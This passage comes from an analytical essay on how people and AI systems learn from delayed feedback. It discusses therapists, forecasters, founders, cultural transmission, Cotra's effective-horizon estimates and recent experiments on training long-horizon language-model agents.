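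Weekly production reports would mislead this manager as much as monthly ones. The manager needs to know that improvements take a year to show up in production, or to measure something that responds sooner, such as the share of faulty parts.

Repenning and Sterman saw this happen in a manufacturing company. Managers there pressured workers, saw output rise and concluded that pressure was the best policy. Over time, they also came to believe that the workers were lazy and needed constant supervision, a belief that can take hold even when it is false.

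In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) ran two experiments with a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both experienced managers and other participants towards strategies that brought quick gains, even when those strategies were worse. The managers also held more firmly to their existing beliefs, and they did worse than people without their experience when the simulated firm didn't work the way they expected. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* reports a similar experiment in which random variation in results harmed learning only when delays were short. Perhaps people with long delays were learning so little that noise could hardly reduce their learning further.

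### Therapists who can see their patients' progress

Psychotherapists find out how their work turned out much sooner than factory managers or strategists do. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) followed 170 therapists at an American university's counselling centre for almost five years on average, and for up to 18. Before every session, their 6,591 patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life, and the therapists could look at the scores whenever they liked. A typical course of treatment lasted about two months.

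Earlier studies had mostly compared experienced and inexperienced therapists at a single point in time. Such comparisons can mislead because the two groups may differ in other ways, and therapists who do badly may leave the profession. Goldberg and colleagues instead compared each therapist's later patients with the same therapist's earlier ones. The centre assigned patients mainly by which therapist had a free appointment, so experienced therapists weren't systematically given the hardest cases.

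On average, patients improved very slightly less as their therapists gained experience. The decline was too small to matter much to any patient, but it is striking that therapists as a group did not get better. The decline remained after the researchers allowed for how distressed patients were at the start and how many sessions they had. Some therapists did get better. Experienced therapists also lost fewer patients after only one or two sessions, so they may have learned to keep people in treatment without learning to help them more.

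Germer and colleagues (2022) replicated Goldberg and colleagues' analysis and found largely no association between a therapist's experience and how well patients did. Chow, who studies how therapists develop, reports a similar result from a sample in the United Kingdom.

The evidence that some therapists outperform others is much stronger than the evidence that therapists improve with experience. *Predicting treatment success and failure* (2025) reports that patients of the best quarter of therapists had improved about as much by their second session as patients of the worst quarter had by their tenth. Ranking therapists by results exaggerates the gap, because some of those at the top were lucky, but luck probably doesn't explain all of it.

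Noise may explain why the therapists didn't learn more from their scores. Suppose a therapist tries a new technique that improves results by 0.2 standard deviations, a small but worthwhile amount. The therapist would need about 390 patients treated the old way and 390 the new way to detect the difference by the statistical standard used for the strategist's projects. Half the therapists in the study had 19 patients or fewer in the records, and the busiest had 360. Their effective horizon could be longer than their careers, even though each result arrived within months.

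The scores also showed whether a patient was getting better, but not what the therapist should have done differently. In a second long-term study from 2016, Goldberg and other colleagues studied an agency that gave its therapists clearer feedback and encouraged them to practise specific skills. Therapists there did seem to improve with experience. The study had no comparison group, so something else about the agency may explain the improvement, but the result fits the evidence that feedback works better when it shows people how to do the task.

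### Forecasting next year and the next quarter-century

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from experts and compared them with what happened. By 2005 he had found that the experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible because large historical developments are too complex to predict. To illustrate this, they asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

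Tetlock's later research is the best evidence against this pessimism. Between 2011 and 2015, his team ran forecasting tournaments with questions that usually had answers within months, so people could see their scores and adjust. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that forecasters randomly chosen to receive less than an hour of training in reasoning about probabilities made errors 6 to 11 per cent smaller than untrained forecasters did in each of four years. People who practised more also did better.

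The training evidently caused that difference, but the difference was modest. The tournaments measured error as the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who gives a 70 per cent chance to an event that then happens has an error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Reducing this by 10 per cent gives 0.081, the error of someone who said 71.5 per cent.

The best forecasters had a much larger advantage. Each year, the team picked out the most accurate 2 per cent and put them in groups together, and they stayed well ahead the following year. If they had only been lucky, they would have fallen back to the average. Working with other good forecasters probably helped them too. Still, the tournaments support all four claims about learning for forecasts that people can check within a year.

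Whether anyone can learn to forecast decades ahead is harder to show. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions concerned things that rarely change. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Long-range political forecasting is therefore sometimes possible, and Kahneman and Klein's verdict was too sweeping.

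The specialists can't have learned this by making 25-year forecasts and waiting, because someone who made one at 30 would be 55 before learning the result. They presumably relied on what they knew about reactors, alliances and governments. Short-range results could still have helped, because accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where experts had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. A forecaster who can't beat a newspaper reader over five years therefore has good reason not to trust their judgement over 25.

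### Luck, selection and founders who succeed twice

Some people would have long records of success by chance alone, so such a record is not proof of skill. Suppose 1,000 people each complete eight projects in a career, and every project succeeds or fails on the flip of a coin. The chance of eight successes is 1/2⁸ = 1/256, so about four people will succeed every time, and about 31 more will fail only once. The four may sincerely believe that they have learned how to choose projects, and others may ask them to explain their methods, even though their next project still has a 50 per cent chance of failing.

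A perfect record is stronger evidence of skill when people's success rates differ more. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people have real skill and succeed 80 per cent of the time, while the other 900 succeed half the time by luck. About 17 of the skilled people (100 × 0.8⁸) and 3.5 of the others will have perfect records, so someone with eight successes is very probably skilled. If skill raises the success rate only to 60 per cent, about 1.7 skilled people will have perfect records, and two-thirds of all perfect records will belong to the unskilled. A 10-point advantage is large for a strategist, so a perfect record in strategy may well be luck.

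Selection can make a whole profession appear to learn. Suppose that, of the 1,000 coin-flippers, the 250 who fail at both of their first two projects leave. The remaining 750 have 1,000 successes from 1,500 projects, a rate of 67 per cent, though nobody has any skill. Only half of their later projects will succeed, which will reveal their lack of skill. But if people differ in ability, the less able will leave more often, and the veterans' later projects will also go better than those of beginners, even if no individual has improved.

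Some founders start more than one company, so researchers can test whether their success is more than luck. In *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship*, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010) studied founders backed by venture capital and counted a company as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded once had about a 30 per cent chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with roughly 20 per cent for first-time founders and for those whose previous company had failed. If success were pure luck, all three groups would have had the same chance, so this is good evidence that some founders have a lasting advantage.

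Part of that advantage may come from reputation. Suppliers, customers and employees may be more willing to commit to someone who has succeeded before, which makes another success more likely. But successful founders were also better at picking the right industry and the right year to start, which looks more like judgement. Any one founder could have picked well twice by luck, but the pattern held across many founders.

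Fixed differences between founders could produce almost the same figures without any learning. Suppose a third of founders have a 40 per cent chance of success with every company they start, and the rest have a 10 per cent chance. First-time founders then succeed 20 per cent of the time (⅓ × 40 + ⅔ × 10). The better founders account for two-thirds of those successes, so founders who succeed the first time have a 30 per cent chance of succeeding the second time (⅔ × 40 + ⅓ × 10). Those who fail the first time have a 17.5 per cent chance.

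In the real data, founders who had failed did slightly better than 17.5 per cent. They may have learned something from running a company, but investors had also chosen to back them again and had probably turned down the least promising founders. Either way, the difference is only a few percentage points, so learning from their own failures can have added little to their chances. Founders might learn more from success, but the figures don't distinguish such learning from ability they already had. In the invented example, the more able founders have a 40 per cent chance from their first company onwards, before they could have learned from any final outcome of their own.

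## What evolution and culture have already learned

If some founders are better from their first company onwards, their ability must come from something other than the results of their own companies. Part of it may come from parents, teachers and employers, who learned from people before them, and part may be inherited. A strategist might be able to learn from weekly feedback only because the slow part of the learning already happened, through culture and evolution. In that case, a successful career is poor evidence that short-term feedback is enough to master long tasks.

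The AI Futures Project raises this objection when it compares people with AI systems. People train on their own lives, but in a sense they have also trained on long tasks, such as finding mates and avoiding predators, for hundreds of millions of years, and their genome carries the results.

### Selection for fast learners

Cotra turns the objection into an argument about the effective horizon length of training transformative AI:

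1. Such a system would probably have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does.
2. The standard training method, which adjusts a network's parameters slightly after each batch of examples, is far less efficient. A professional player of the video game StarCraft trains for a few years, but the program AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play.
3. Researchers had used that method for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so they probably can't design an efficient learner by hand. They would have to use the inefficient method to search for a network that has a better way of learning, which is called meta-learning.
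4. People's ability to learn quickly is probably the product of a similar search. Natural selection favoured better learners over hundreds of millions of generations, which typically lasted months or years.
5. If it took about a generation to tell which of two similar animals learned better, it might take a similar amount of experience to tell which of two similar networks does.

Cotra calls this a naive default, and the last step is the weakest. Selection took a generation because it depended on how many offspring an animal raised. An engineer can instead directly measure how fast a system learns. For a system that learns new video games as quickly as people do, Cotra herself assumes an effective horizon of one subjective hour.

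The argument is stronger for learning that takes years. An engineer may have to give two systems ten years of experience each to find out which becomes the better researcher, unless early progress predicts later progress.

### What fits in a genome

Cotra also gives a reason to think that evolution passed on fairly little. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, roughly as many as a mouse's. Each letter is one of four chemicals and so carries two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. Everything people inherit through their genes has to fit in that space, including the instructions for building organs such as the liver.

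In Cotra's formula, networks with more parameters need more training data. She assumes that an ordinary network capable of transformative work would have about 300 trillion parameters. If a network could instead have one parameter per byte of the genome, it would need only 750 million. Her median estimate of the training computation would then fall from about 10³⁸ operations to 3 × 10³³, a factor of roughly 30,000, even though the horizon would still be years long.

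She doubted that researchers could design such a compact network soon. She thought it more plausible that an ordinary network would need only a genome's worth of long-horizon examples, though in 2020 she was somewhat sceptical of that too.

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated that the genome could hold only a tiny fraction of a complete list of the brain's connections. By his estimate, the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections in total. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so the list would take at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, roughly 1/600,000 of that amount.

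The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a full wiring diagram of one. Zador argues that such rules can still produce most of what animals do. For example, related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species digs like its biological parents.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ability a short set of rules can encode. They trained a small neural network, standing in for the genome, to set the connections of a network 322 times larger that reads handwritten digits. Before any further training, the larger network read 94 per cent of new digits correctly, compared with 98 per cent for a fully trained network and 10 per cent for one with random connections.

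Shuvaev and colleagues repeated this with colour photographs and 92-fold compression. The network started at 76 per cent, against 89 per cent for a fully trained one, but improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level. Cotra's argument depends on inherited learning speed, but they had selected their networks for initial performance, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small genome could also encode learning speed.

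A small genome may also have taken a very large amount of computation to find. Guessing all ten choices in the firm's labyrinth took 1,024 attempts on average, though the answer fits in ten bits. Cotra roughly estimates that animals' nervous systems have performed 10⁴¹ operations since the first neurons, about 30 million times her genome-based figure.

The biologist can't have inherited knowledge of laboratories, because they are far too recent. At most, she inherited more general traits, such as curiosity, a good memory or a readiness to learn from other people.

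### A video game without familiar cues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on what they already know. In the study's game, players had to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The instructions didn't mention the goal, and the only reward came at the end. The researchers then changed how the game looked without changing how it worked, and gave each version to 120 new players.

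| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects masked | 20 | 40 |

The 20-minute figure may be too low, because many players gave up on that version and they were probably the slower ones.

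In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Prior knowledge had given people a subgoal, so they could tell they were making progress long before the game rewarded them. A first-time founder who feels encouraged by a successful pilot may be using prior knowledge similarly.

The experiment doesn't separate what people inherited from what they learned as children. People have to learn that keys open doors, but the tendency to notice distinct objects may be partly innate. Cotra suggests that babies may also start with some grasp of faces, language and physics.

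Familiar pictures also don't explain most of the difference between people and machines. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the usual pictures and 6,500 without them, while a learning program needed about 4 million either way. Even without the pictures, people were about 600 times as efficient. They still knew about arrow keys and gravity, and they may also have been better at learning from what happened.

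### Poison that takes years to show

People can also pass on knowledge without genes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's best-known example is bitter manioc, also called cassava, a root that releases cyanide when crushed or chewed. Tukanoan women in the Amazon spend about a quarter of their day detoxifying it, according to a passage from Henrich quoted in the online post *Cassavas*. Someone who skipped a few steps would save time every day and might see no harm for years or decades. Yet societies in the Americas have relied on bitter manioc for thousands of years and show no evidence of chronic cyanide poisoning, according to another passage from Henrich, quoted in Further or Alternatively's *Manioc and Maniacs* (2019).

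To test one of the steps, a woman would have to leave it out for years, then rule out every other cause of any illness in her family. According to Henrich, nobody needs to do this, because people copy their elders and occasionally change something, and the changes that work tend to survive.

Some of the harm from cassava appears quickly, which complicates the example. The Australian National University describes one nerve disease linked to cassava that usually develops over months or years, and another, konzo, that paralyses the legs abruptly. People could have learned to prevent sudden poisoning by trial and error, but they would have had much more trouble noticing the slower harms. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* reports that amounts of cyanide too small to cause konzo may impair children's mental development.

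The plant's later history is also ambiguous. The Portuguese took bitter cassava from the Amazon to the Congo basin in 1558, according to the NIH, and outbreaks of konzo still occur there. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* reports that these outbreaks happen mainly when food is short and people often don't process the roots for long enough. Hunger may therefore explain many of these cases better than the idea that the plant arrived without the knowledge of how to prepare it.

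### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Experimenters in Lille tested whether people can improve a technology without knowing why it works. Students adjusted weights on the four spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each student had five tries, then passed the settings and speeds from the last two to the next student in a chain of five.

On their final tries, the first students in each chain averaged 124 metres an hour and the fifth averaged 146, close to the maximum of about 154. The students also had to predict which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, so their predictions did not improve along with their wheels.

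In other chains, students also passed on a written theory, but this made little difference to how fast the wheels improved. A wheel's speed depends on how close its weights are to the hub and where its centre of mass is. Students who inherited a theory about one of these factors learned more about that factor and less about the other, partly because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with 90 people. The wheels got faster again, and scores on the prediction test were again unrelated to speed. But people's written theories became more accurate over the first four positions in the chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels when they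 had practised building them. Improvement may therefore need less understanding than one would expect, but the experiment doesn't show that people had no understanding.

Both studies show that knowledge can build up from person to person when people see each result within about half a minute. They did not test whether it can build up when results take years to arrive.

### Selection among firms and schools of thought

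When results take years, people may be unable to tell which practice works better. The better practice can still spread if successful practices last longer and people copy what has lasted. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, reports that selectively copying successful solutions is enough to improve them over generations.

Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and half of them keep enough cash to get through a bad year. Over a decade, 60 per cent of those firms survive, compared with 50 per cent of the others. That leaves 300 cautious firms and 250 others. If new founders replace the failed firms and copy survivors at random, 55 per cent of all firms will then keep a reserve. At these rates, the ratio of cautious firms to others grows by a fifth every decade, so cautious firms make up 71 per cent of the total after fifty years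 and 86 per cent after a hundred.

No manager has to compare the two groups. A founder in the fiftieth year may keep a reserve just because that is how firms are run, and she will benefit from failures that happened before she was born. A thousand firms running side by side produce enough evidence in ten years to detect a difference this large, which would take one strategist working alone millennia.

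This process is slow and indiscriminate. A founder who copies a surviving firm also copies habits that had nothing to do with its survival. Selection favours whatever keeps firms alive, which could include lobbying against competitors as well as making good products.

Schools of thought could store experience in the same way. If a laboratory's findings hold up, its students may get more jobs and teach its habits to their own students. But universities often hire people for their publications, years before anyone knows which findings will last. If journals prefer clean results, the supervisor who taught the biologist to drop awkward samples may have more academic descendants than a careful rival. The habit then spreads because it gets people hired, so its popularity isn't evidence that it produces lasting findings.

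### Sutton's doubts about imitation

Sutton gives culture a much smaller role. In the interview with Patel, he accepted Henrich's argument that nobody could work out how to hunt seals in the Arctic without copying their elders, but he called such learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". Babies wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use. He also said that squirrels learn about the world without going to school, and that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

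Zador would also object to the squirrel example, but for a different reason. Squirrels can jump between trees within months of birth, and he uses this to argue that animals inherit much of their ability and have too little time to learn it all.

Zebra finches fit part of Sutton's view. A young finch gets its standard for how a song should sound from a tutor, but the tutor can't show it how to move the muscles that produce the song, so the bird has to find that out by practising. People may also get their standards from someone else, even if they spend most of their learning hours on trial and error.

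Henrich's stories about lost European explorers suggest that culture supplies more than a small part of people's skills. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), explorers stranded in unfamiliar places usually starved, even with plenty of food around them. They were presumably as capable of trial and error as the local people, but lacked their knowledge. They also had very little time, so the stories don't show what they could have learned in ten years with enough to eat.

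### Copying the results

If much of the slow learning has already happened through culture, a newcomer may be able to skip it. A Tukanoan girl can learn to prepare manioc by watching her mother, who can correct a mistake the same afternoon, so the girl doesn't have to wait to see whether anyone falls ill. Her effective horizon is only the time it takes to find out whether she is preparing it her mother's way.

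Cotra makes a similar point about small children, who generally work for adults' immediate approval. Adults can approve of habits that pay off years later, such as brushing teeth and doing homework, so a child can learn to brush without first losing teeth.

An artificial learner could inherit evaluators too, by imitating people or learning to predict what they approve of. Copying what people inherit through their genes would be much harder, because researchers would first have to work out how the genome builds a brain, or find an equally good method of their own. They may not need to do this if a system can learn good judgement from people's behaviour. But imitation might pass on people's conclusions without their ability to learn quickly, which is what Cotra's argument is about.

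So the objection is correct that people don't master long tasks from short feedback alone, but it doesn't follow that the next learner has to repeat the long trials.

Copying is less reliable when the world has changed, as it had for the mentor who learned to use sequencing sparingly. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works may be unable to adapt it to new materials or a new environment. A family that moves somewhere with little water can't tell which steps of preparing manioc it could safely shorten unless it knows that the aim is to remove a poison.

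People also can't copy a result that doesn't exist yet. If the biologist chooses a question that no laboratory has tried to answer, she can still learn from others how to run experiments and manage a team. Their experience with similar questions may help her guess whether hers is worth five years. But if her question differs from those in some way that matters, neither she nor a machine trained on everything her field has written can look up the answer, and someone will have to do the project to find out.

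## Does this imply a short effective horizon for artificial learners?

Even if someone has to spend five years answering the biologist's question, learning to choose such questions well might not take thousands of five-year projects. For an AI system the difference could be very expensive, because Cotra's estimate of training computation is proportional to the effective horizon. The argument that machines could manage with a short one starts from human careers:

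1. People acquire long-horizon skills.
2. They see only a few final outcomes.
3. Intermediate feedback must therefore do most of the teaching.
4. Artificial learners can have equivalent feedback.
5. Their effective horizon can therefore be far shorter than the nominal horizon of the work.

### Where the argument is weak

People may not acquire long-horizon skills at all. Luck and selection can produce long records of success, and the therapists who could see their patients' scores got no better with experience. But the argument requires only that some people learn, and forecasters seem to learn when they can check their answers within a year. Where people learn little, machines also have less skill to match. If strategists choose markets no better after twenty years than after two, a system could equal them without learning from a five-year result.

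People also see more final outcomes than their own. The biologist hears how colleagues' projects ended, and her mentor has seen thirty projects end. This mostly helps the argument, because she can learn in an hour how a five-year project turned out, and a language model can read about many more projects than she can. However, published accounts are a poor sample because scientists rarely write up the projects they abandon. Business historians also know the ending before they start to explain it.

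The weakest part of the argument is the inference that people learn mostly from intermediate feedback, because much of their ability to interpret that feedback seems to come from other people, and perhaps from evolution. Someone who already has a good evaluator can still learn much of the rest from intermediate feedback, but how much experience it took to produce that evaluator is a separate question.

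Machines can't inherit a human genome, but engineers can train an evaluator on people's judgements or on records of how past projects turned out. The evaluator will make mistakes, and a system that tries a million plans will find the ones the evaluator overrates. A launch discount that might mislead the strategist once every five years could mislead the system a thousand times a day.

The remedy is to keep checking the evaluator against final outcomes, which machines can do faster because many copies can work in parallel. The strategist would have needed almost 4,000 years to test one new habit this way. A company could give each of the 776 five-year projects in that test to a separate copy of an AI system and have the answer in five years. It would still have to pay for all the projects and find 776 comparable markets to enter.

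A large amount of quick feedback is also not enough to support the last step of the argument, because a small amount of slow feedback can dominate the average.

### How a little slow feedback changes the average

With one piece of feedback a week, a forty-year career brings 1,920 weekly signals and eight final outcomes, each after 240 working weeks. The average wait is

(1,920 × 1 + 8 × 240) / (1,920 + 8) = 3,840 / 1,928 ≈ 2 weeks

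or about 1/120 of the length of a project. The eight outcomes make up 0.4 per cent of the signals but account for half of the average.

Two weeks is a fair estimate only if a weekly signal is as informative as a final outcome. If the signals are noisy, with a correlation of 0.3, about 11 of them are as informative as one outcome. The 1,920 signals are then worth about 175 outcomes, and the average rises to 3,840 / 183 ≈ 21 weeks. Luck in the final outcomes would raise both estimates. If the weekly signals are biased, the average means very little.

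Cotra considered three ways in which quick and slow learning might combine in training an AI system. In the most optimistic one, nearly all of the training consists of learning to predict what comes next, such as the next word of a text. This gives the system feedback at every step, and the concepts it learns might carry over to long tasks with very little extra practice.

In a more pessimistic version, a small but significant share of the data must have long horizons, perhaps because the system has to learn to master complex new skills over months or years. If 1 per cent of the data has a one-year horizon, the average horizon is at least 0.01 × 365 ≈ 3.7 days, even if everything else takes a second. Nearly all the computation then goes to that 1 per cent. At 10 per cent, the average is more than a month.

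Her third version has ten horizons, from 1 subjective second to 10⁹ (about 32 years), each ten times as long as the one before. The shortest gets a share q of the data, the next gets the same share of what remains, and so on, with everything left over going to the longest. A high q means that skills learned quickly transfer well to longer tasks. The results for 0.2 and 0.8 are Cotra's, and the same formula gives the other two:

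| q | Share of data with the longest horizon | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds |

Each level needs ten times the resources per example as the one below it but has 1 − q times as many examples, so it uses 10 × (1 − q) times the resources in total. At q = 0.9 this factor is 1, and all the levels except the last use the same amount. At q = 0.2 it is 8, and the longest horizon uses almost all the resources. The whole disagreement about horizons is about the value of q, which nobody has measured for real work.

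Cotra began by favouring the pessimistic version but ended up very uncertain. In 2020 she estimated the computation needed to train a transformative system with that year's methods. Her median was about 10³¹ operations for short horizons (typically 32 subjective seconds), 3 × 10³⁴ for medium ones (8.8 hours) and 10³⁸ for long ones (one year).

An average horizon of two 40-hour weeks over a career would be about nine times the medium figure. With the noisier feedback, the average would be 21 weeks, or about a tenth of the long figure. The noise in a person's weekly feedback could therefore change the estimated cost of training a comparable machine by a large factor, even if the events of the career were the same.

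### Reasons to expect a shorter horizon

Cotra gave several reasons why researchers might avoid the long horizons that her evolutionary argument suggests. One is that judging work may be easier than doing it. If so, researchers could use a modest number of human opinions to train a small network to predict what people would approve of, then use that network to grade a much larger one millions of times. The larger network would get its feedback immediately, even though the opinions behind that feedback might reflect decades of experience.

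A long-horizon decision may also consist of short reasoning steps. Someone who sells a company might explain that the offer is high, that only rapid growth would justify refusing it, and that they have no good ideas for growing. Researchers could train a system on steps like these, let it chain many of them together, and then train it to reach the same conclusion directly. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go, learns in a similar way. It searches many possible moves and then trains itself to choose what the search recommended. The method depends on the steps being sound, but plausible reasoning about a market can still start from a false assumption.

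Some of what a system has to learn over long periods may be very simple. Cotra imagined a robot that must learn to control a complicated body and also to discover that walking left for 10,000 steps brings a reward. Walking is hard to learn but gives quick feedback. The direction takes 10,000 steps to test but is only one fact. Suppose the robot needs a million short examples and 100 long ones:

(1,000,000 × 1 + 100 × 10,000) / 1,000,100 ≈ 2 steps

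The average is tiny because so little depends on the long examples. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota may be a real case of a short effective horizon. Its games lasted about twenty minutes, but it became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes, largely by winning fights through fast and precise play. Its strategy over the whole game was mediocre, but still good enough to beat people. A business strategist who chooses the wrong country to enter can't make up for it by doing daily tasks faster.

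A system also might not have to run while it waits for a result. A venture capitalist can decide in a week whether to back a company, though the company may take ten years to succeed or fail. By Cotra's measure, the decision could count as only a week of subjective time. Her formula leaves out the wait, but a developer who trained a system on the results of investments made today would not get most of those results until the 2030s, no matter how cheap the computation was.

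Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, argued for value functions in a 2025 interview with Patel. A language model being trained to reason usually works through a whole problem and learns nothing until its answer is graded. Sutskever pointed out that if the model finds after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless, a value function could pass that information back to the point where it chose the approach. Sutton makes a similar point about founders. Both arguments assume that the learner can recognise a hopeless approach before it fails, which is easier when working on a proof than when running a business.

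The AI Futures Project puts more weight on general skills such as memory, planning and learning new skills, which let people divide a big project into subgoals. If these skills work for tasks of any length, a system might need to learn more to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, even though both are roughly 100,000-fold increases. The group also notes that people reach adulthood with experience of tasks of many lengths, from taking a step to writing term papers and keeping friends.

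This leaves open whether people must have finished a project of similar length before they can do a long one well. A biologist starting her first laboratory has probably finished a doctorate, which takes years, and a first-time founder may have run shorter projects for an employer. If they can extend what they learned there to longer projects, q is high. But new difficulties appear as projects get longer. Staff leave, prices change, and the founder is bound by decisions from years ago that nobody wrote down. People also often move to longer projects with a supervisor or an experienced investor watching, so their success doesn't prove that they could have managed alone.

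A short horizon also isn't enough to make a good learner. The system needs an evaluator that can tell good work from bad, it has to try things worth evaluating, and training has to be able to change how it works. If a system has excellent judgement of research questions but only proposes small variations on published ones, it will gain little from that judgement, even with more frequent feedback.

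### Experiments with longer tasks

Researchers have tested parts of this argument on real systems, though most of their experiments lengthen the task without delaying the result by more than a few hours. Even a task's length is hard to measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the system. A long run may also only be a sign of poor work, since repeated mistakes can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

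According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on language-model agents, a single reward or a pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers have mostly responded by creating feedback on individual steps. The biologist does the same when she runs a pilot, but some experiments suggest that systems can make considerable progress without step-by-step feedback.

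Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, built long problems out of short ones. They took school mathematics questions and used the answer to each as a number in the next, so that a chain of five had only one final answer. The model got a reward only if that answer was right. In the method they proposed, it practised single questions first, then chains of two, and so on up to five. Other copies of the model spent the same amount of computation on single questions alone or on chains of five alone. The percentages of correct answers were:

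| Questions in chain | Before training | Single questions only | Chains of five only | Gradually longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

A model that gets 82.8 per cent of single questions right should get 0.828² ≈ 69 per cent of pairs right if its errors are independent, but this model got only 35 per cent. Working through a chain therefore takes some skill that single questions don't exercise, such as keeping track of earlier answers. Practising single questions hardly improved that skill, which counts against the idea that short tasks alone will teach long ones. However, the model improved on chains of eight after practising chains of no more than five, and its score on a much harder mathematics competition rose from 5.1 to 10.5 per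 cent. The model was small and far stronger ones now exist, so the comparison between methods matters more than the scores.

Training on long chains from the start failed because the model almost never earned a reward. If each new link has a 50 per cent chance of success, a model that has mastered nine links will succeed on about half its attempts at ten. Motwani and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length when training starts at full length, but much more slowly when the length increases gradually. Gradual training does about as well as rewarding every correct step. The proof assumes that the model keeps its earlier skills and can separately learn what each extra link requires.

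Motwani and colleagues also reached about the same accuracy after replacing some of the long chains with short ones, though this took more computation overall. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes q is high. But gradual training works here because a chain of two questions has its own right answer, while the first year of the biologist's project has none unless an evaluator supplies one.

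Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, kept the reasoning the same and changed only the number of actions a task required. Increasing that number was enough to make training unstable. Training became steadier, and performance improved on Sudoku, a sliding-block puzzle and web navigation, when the agent could bundle several actions into one or aim for subgoals. Agents trained this way could often handle longer versions of a task without further practice. *Reasoning Cache* similarly reports a method that lets models keep improving over reasoning ten times as long as any they saw in training.

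However, skills learned on short tasks don't always transfer to longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model learned to complete four-step tasks perfectly by copying correct examples, but it completed only 25 per cent of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones. Training it directly on the longer tasks helped. The longer tasks also involved more files and other material, so the number of steps may not have been the only obstacle.

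Other researchers reward models for reaching milestones. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) divides each attempt at the milestones it reached, so that a late mistake doesn't count against good early steps. With a standard method, the model had learned nothing from more than 73 per cent of attempts. The advantage of milestones grew from 26 to 74 per cent as tasks got longer. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), milestone rewards raised one model's success rate on web tasks from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent. The previous best openly available system had reached 38.4 per cent, so much of that rise may have come from training itself rather than from the milestone rewards.

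These milestones were reliable because the tasks took place on a computer, where reaching the right page is part of finishing the task. A good first year of sales is a much less certain step towards a lasting business.

The experiment in *KLong* (2026) comes closest to professional work. Its full tasks can take more than 12 hours, so training on complete attempts from the beginning was impractical. *KLong* instead raised the time limit in stages and used a second model to grade the agent's code against detailed criteria. The agent therefore learned from that model's assessment of unfinished work, as a pupil learns from a mentor. It still received the assessment within hours, and the criteria described work that people already knew how to check.

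### Learning from results that took years

A system can learn from slow results without waiting for them if people have already recorded enough of them. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair having many more citations than the other. They showed a model the two titles and abstracts and rewarded it for choosing the more cited paper.

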